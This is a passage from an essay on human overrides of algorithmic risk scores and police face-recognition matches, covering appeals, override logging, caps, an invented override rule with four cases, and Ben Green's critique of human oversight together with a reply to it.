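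Many people would accept that ratio for an arrest. But Huq warns that wrongful clearances also do harm, because someone released by mistake may commit a violent crime. Spain made the opposite choice in its domestic-violence system, because a wrongly low risk level endangers the woman the police are supposed to protect. Overrides should be easier in the direction where mistakes do less harm, which isn't always the direction that favours the person scored.

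### Deadlines and appeals

An official who never answers a request for an override has in effect refused it without giving a reason. Jalil Richardson's time cards did not help him until someone looked at them. A deadline pushes officials to decide, but the agency has to keep enough staff available to meet it, and they may rush their work. The agency also needs a rule for what happens when a deadline passes, since otherwise officials can miss it without consequence.

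Maricopa tried something similar for young people already in detention. From April 2007 to late 2011, probation officers had to record why each youth was there, the date of the next hearing and what they would recommend at it, and supervisors periodically reviewed the entries. The requirement first covered every youth, then only those held for more than seven days, and later only those held for more than 14. The average stay fell to 12.6 days in 2009, but it had begun to fall in 2006, before the requirement started, and it had risen to 13.8 days by 2012.

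An appeal can expose a missing or improper reason because someone new reviews the decision. But Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Green adds that remedies can be slow. Huq expects wealth and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Automatic review for everyone in custody would deal with much of this, but it would also mean reviewing the cases of many people who have nothing new to say.

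Appeals also miss favourable overrides. People don't appeal against decisions that clear them, so if a detective drops matches against his friends, a supervisor will find out only by checking a sample of cleared cases.

### Records of officers and groups

Recording how confident reviewers were in each override and how the case turned out, as Meehl suggested, can expose those who rely on hunches, but it takes many cases. If an officer was right in 19 of 20 overrides that he called certain, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. An agency would usually have to pool several officers' overrides, grouped by the type of reason given.

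It also helps to log the direction of each override. Two officers who each override 10% of scores look the same in a simple count, even if one only raises risk levels and the other only lowers them. Under San Luis Obispo County's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual*, supervisors choose from a menu with entries such as "Override High to Low".

Monitoring override rates by officer can reveal unequal treatment, but small numbers are misleading here too. Suppose every officer in a department has 50 cases a year and a 6% chance of overriding each one. About one officer in 13 will override more than 10% of cases in a given year by chance alone.

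Green recommends that agencies track overrides for racial disparities, which earlier studies found in several places. Comparing overall rates is not enough, because equal rates are not always fair. If software returns far more false candidates for Black people than for white people, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test, a careful reviewer will reject more matches for Black people, and equal rejection rates would suggest that reviewers were not checking the matches. It is more useful to compare override rates for people of different races who have the same result and the same kind of evidence.

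### Repairing the system

If the same exception recurs, the agency should change the system, often by adding a stop item, so that the result no longer depends on who reviews the case. Huq's strongest argument against case-by-case review is that it can delay such repairs by making a faulty system tolerable. This can happen if officials correct each case and forget it, but they can also log overrides and use the log to find what needs repair. Huq allows that individual reviews may help diagnose wider problems.

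In Maricopa, one supervisor said the override requests they received were almost always about domestic violence. Some of the young people involved did not need to be locked up, but it seemed wrong to send them home to a parent they had just attacked. They had nowhere else to go, and neither years of approving overrides nor better scoring would have solved that problem.

Revising a scoring form can also move a problem from the score to the overrides. When the county revised its form in 2010, it dropped subjective factors such as gang affiliation, and the question of whether parents were available to supervise. Staff could still override a low score and detain a youth when nobody came to collect him.

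### Caps and empty approvals

If an agency limits the number of overrides to prevent arbitrary ones, its staff may be unable to correct known errors. Suppose the limit is 5%, or 10 in every 200 cases, and a database fault gives 30 of 200 people the wrong score. Even if reviewers spot every error, they can correct only 10, so 20 people keep scores that the reviewers know are wrong.

A trigger for investigation is safer. In a draft of its *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy*, the Minnesota Department of Corrections tells agencies to look further into their use of overrides if these exceed 10% of cases. The first version set the figure at 20%. The federal probation officers' rate of 10.6% would prompt an investigation under the 10% threshold but not under the 20% one. Some rates clearly deserve investigation, such as the 32.5% in a Québec sample of young people studied by Parent et al.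 (2022) in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*. Those overrides nearly always raised the risk level, and they did not improve the predictions.

Low override rates can also cause trouble. According to Green, European and British regulators have warned that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. An agency could then feel pressure from one regulator to override more often and from another to override less. The override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were right. Reviewers should rarely override a system that makes few detectable mistakes, and should override it much more often when its data go wrong.

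Requiring a supervisor's approval has a similar weakness, because a signature doesn't show that the supervisor considered the reason for the override. An agency could test whether this second review has become a formality by occasionally sending supervisors a request with an obviously bad reason.

### One rule and four cases

An agency could combine most of these safeguards in a short written rule. This one is invented.

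1. If a record from an independent source appears to show that a result cannot be right, the reviewer has 24 hours to check the record with its source. If it holds up, or nobody has checked it by then, officers may not arrest or hold the person on the strength of the result.
2. A reviewer may raise a risk level only because of a specific, checkable fact about the person that the score leaves out. A second reviewer must reach the same view from the evidence alone. In an emergency, this can happen up to 24 hours afterwards.
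3. A raised level allows closer supervision and protection for others, but not detention. It ends after 14 days unless both reviewers renew it on current evidence.
4. Other evidence leaves the result in place, but the reviewer must record it and follow up any checkable fact it points to.
5. Reviewers record their reason and confidence for every request, including those they refuse, and later add the outcome. Anyone in custody gets a new reviewer within 48 hours without having to ask.
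6. If the same ground comes up three times in a year, the agency must decide in writing whether to change the system.

Suppose first that a face search matches a man to a robbery, but his time card shows he was at work. The detective phones the employer, who confirms the shift and explains that workers clock in with a fingerprint and that only the payroll office can edit the entries. The detective must then drop the match. The police can still investigate the man if they find other evidence against him, such as his fingerprints on the till. If the employer takes two days to answer, the man stays free until then, which will occasionally help a guilty man with a forged card. If this is the third time in a year that the search has matched someone who lives hundreds of miles away, the agency has to consider printing a home address beside every candidate.

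A second suspect has only his sister's word that he was at home. Her statement counts in his favour when the police decide whether they have grounds for an arrest, but it doesn't require them to drop the match. The detective has to ask her what would confirm it. If she remembers a courier coming to the door, the delivery company may have a time and a signature, which would put him in the same position as the worker with the time card. If she remembers nothing like that, the rule gives him little help even if he is innocent. A looser rule would help him, but it would also help guilty suspects whose relatives lie for them.

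In the third case, an officer thinks that one suspect "doesn't seem the type", or that another seems far too calm. Demeanour is not a record and a second reviewer can't check it, so under the rule it counts neither for nor against a suspect. A hunch can still prompt a useful question. If a suspect looks baffled by a question about Jacksonville, the officer might ask for his address, which can be checked.

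The fourth case is the low-scoring man on probation whose text message threatened a former employer. The officer confirms that the message came from the man's phone. The score has no question about threats, and a second reviewer who reads the message without seeing the officer's recommendation also wants to raise the supervision level. The officer can then arrange a police visit, weekly meetings and a warning to the employer, but doesn't have to wait for the second reviewer before sending someone to the address. If the message is itself a crime, the police can arrest him under the ordinary law. Otherwise the raised level expires after 14 days unless there is still reason to fear him, so he doesn't stay under close supervision just because nobody remembered to lower it.

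### Green's objection

All of these safeguards work only if people can usefully check a system's results. Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, thinks the evidence suggests they can't. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

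Limits on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, since an agency can have someone approve each result without thinking. Green argues that giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and so follow poor recommendations and reject good ones. He cites a study in which London police judged live face matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

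He also doesn't expect "meaningful" review to do much better. Explanations can make people trust a wrong result more, and showing them how a model works can make them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. A score also changes what people pay attention to, so judges who see a risk score may give risk more weight. Agencies usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, yet they rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

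Green also argues that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that changes nothing has no purpose, and that if the court didn't trust COMPAS, it should have barred judges from using it.

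Oversight also shifts blame. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition hadn't failed. Yet he had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Green thinks even perfect reviewers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because accurate surveillance can still be unjust, and good checking would make that surveillance harder to oppose.

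He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify a system before using it, rather than removing people and letting the software decide. He thinks some uses, including police face recognition, should be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if rigorous tests show that it helps.

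The agency would also have to run experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, to show that its reviewers can do their job. It would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

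### A reply for narrow overrides

Most of Green's evidence concerns people who try to judge whether a prediction is good. But a detective who phones an employer doesn't need to understand the software or predict better than it does, because he has a fact the software never received.

Green also argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. This works for common omissions, such as threats on a probation form, but not for every broken-leg case, where a rare fact makes the prediction wrong. Even a system that passed all of Green's tests would sometimes flag a man who was 400 miles away, so someone would need the power to drop the match.

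Newer evidence also counts against his broader claim. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in their child-protection trial if the algorithm alone had chosen which families to investigate, with the same number of investigations. Workers who used the score reduced disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income compared with that estimate. But the bail judges who did worse than an algorithm support Green's claim, so the case for narrow overrides shouldn't depend on reviewers being good at everything.

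Green's point about legitimacy still holds. The power to drop absurd matches doesn't justify a system that produces many of them. When the Jacksonville sheriff's office insisted that a match was only a lead, it shifted blame in much the way he describes. An agency that adopts a narrow rule should publish the number of overrides as a count of the system's known failures, and shouldn't cite the rule as proof that the system is safe.

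The agency could also accept Green's demand for evidence and test the rule first. Officers could work through 200 old case files, with a genuine time card added to 20 of them and a forged one to 20 others. If they dropped most of the matches with genuine cards and caught most of the forgeries, the agency would have some reason to trust them with overrides. If they still chose to arrest the men with genuine cards, Green would be right about this kind of override as well.
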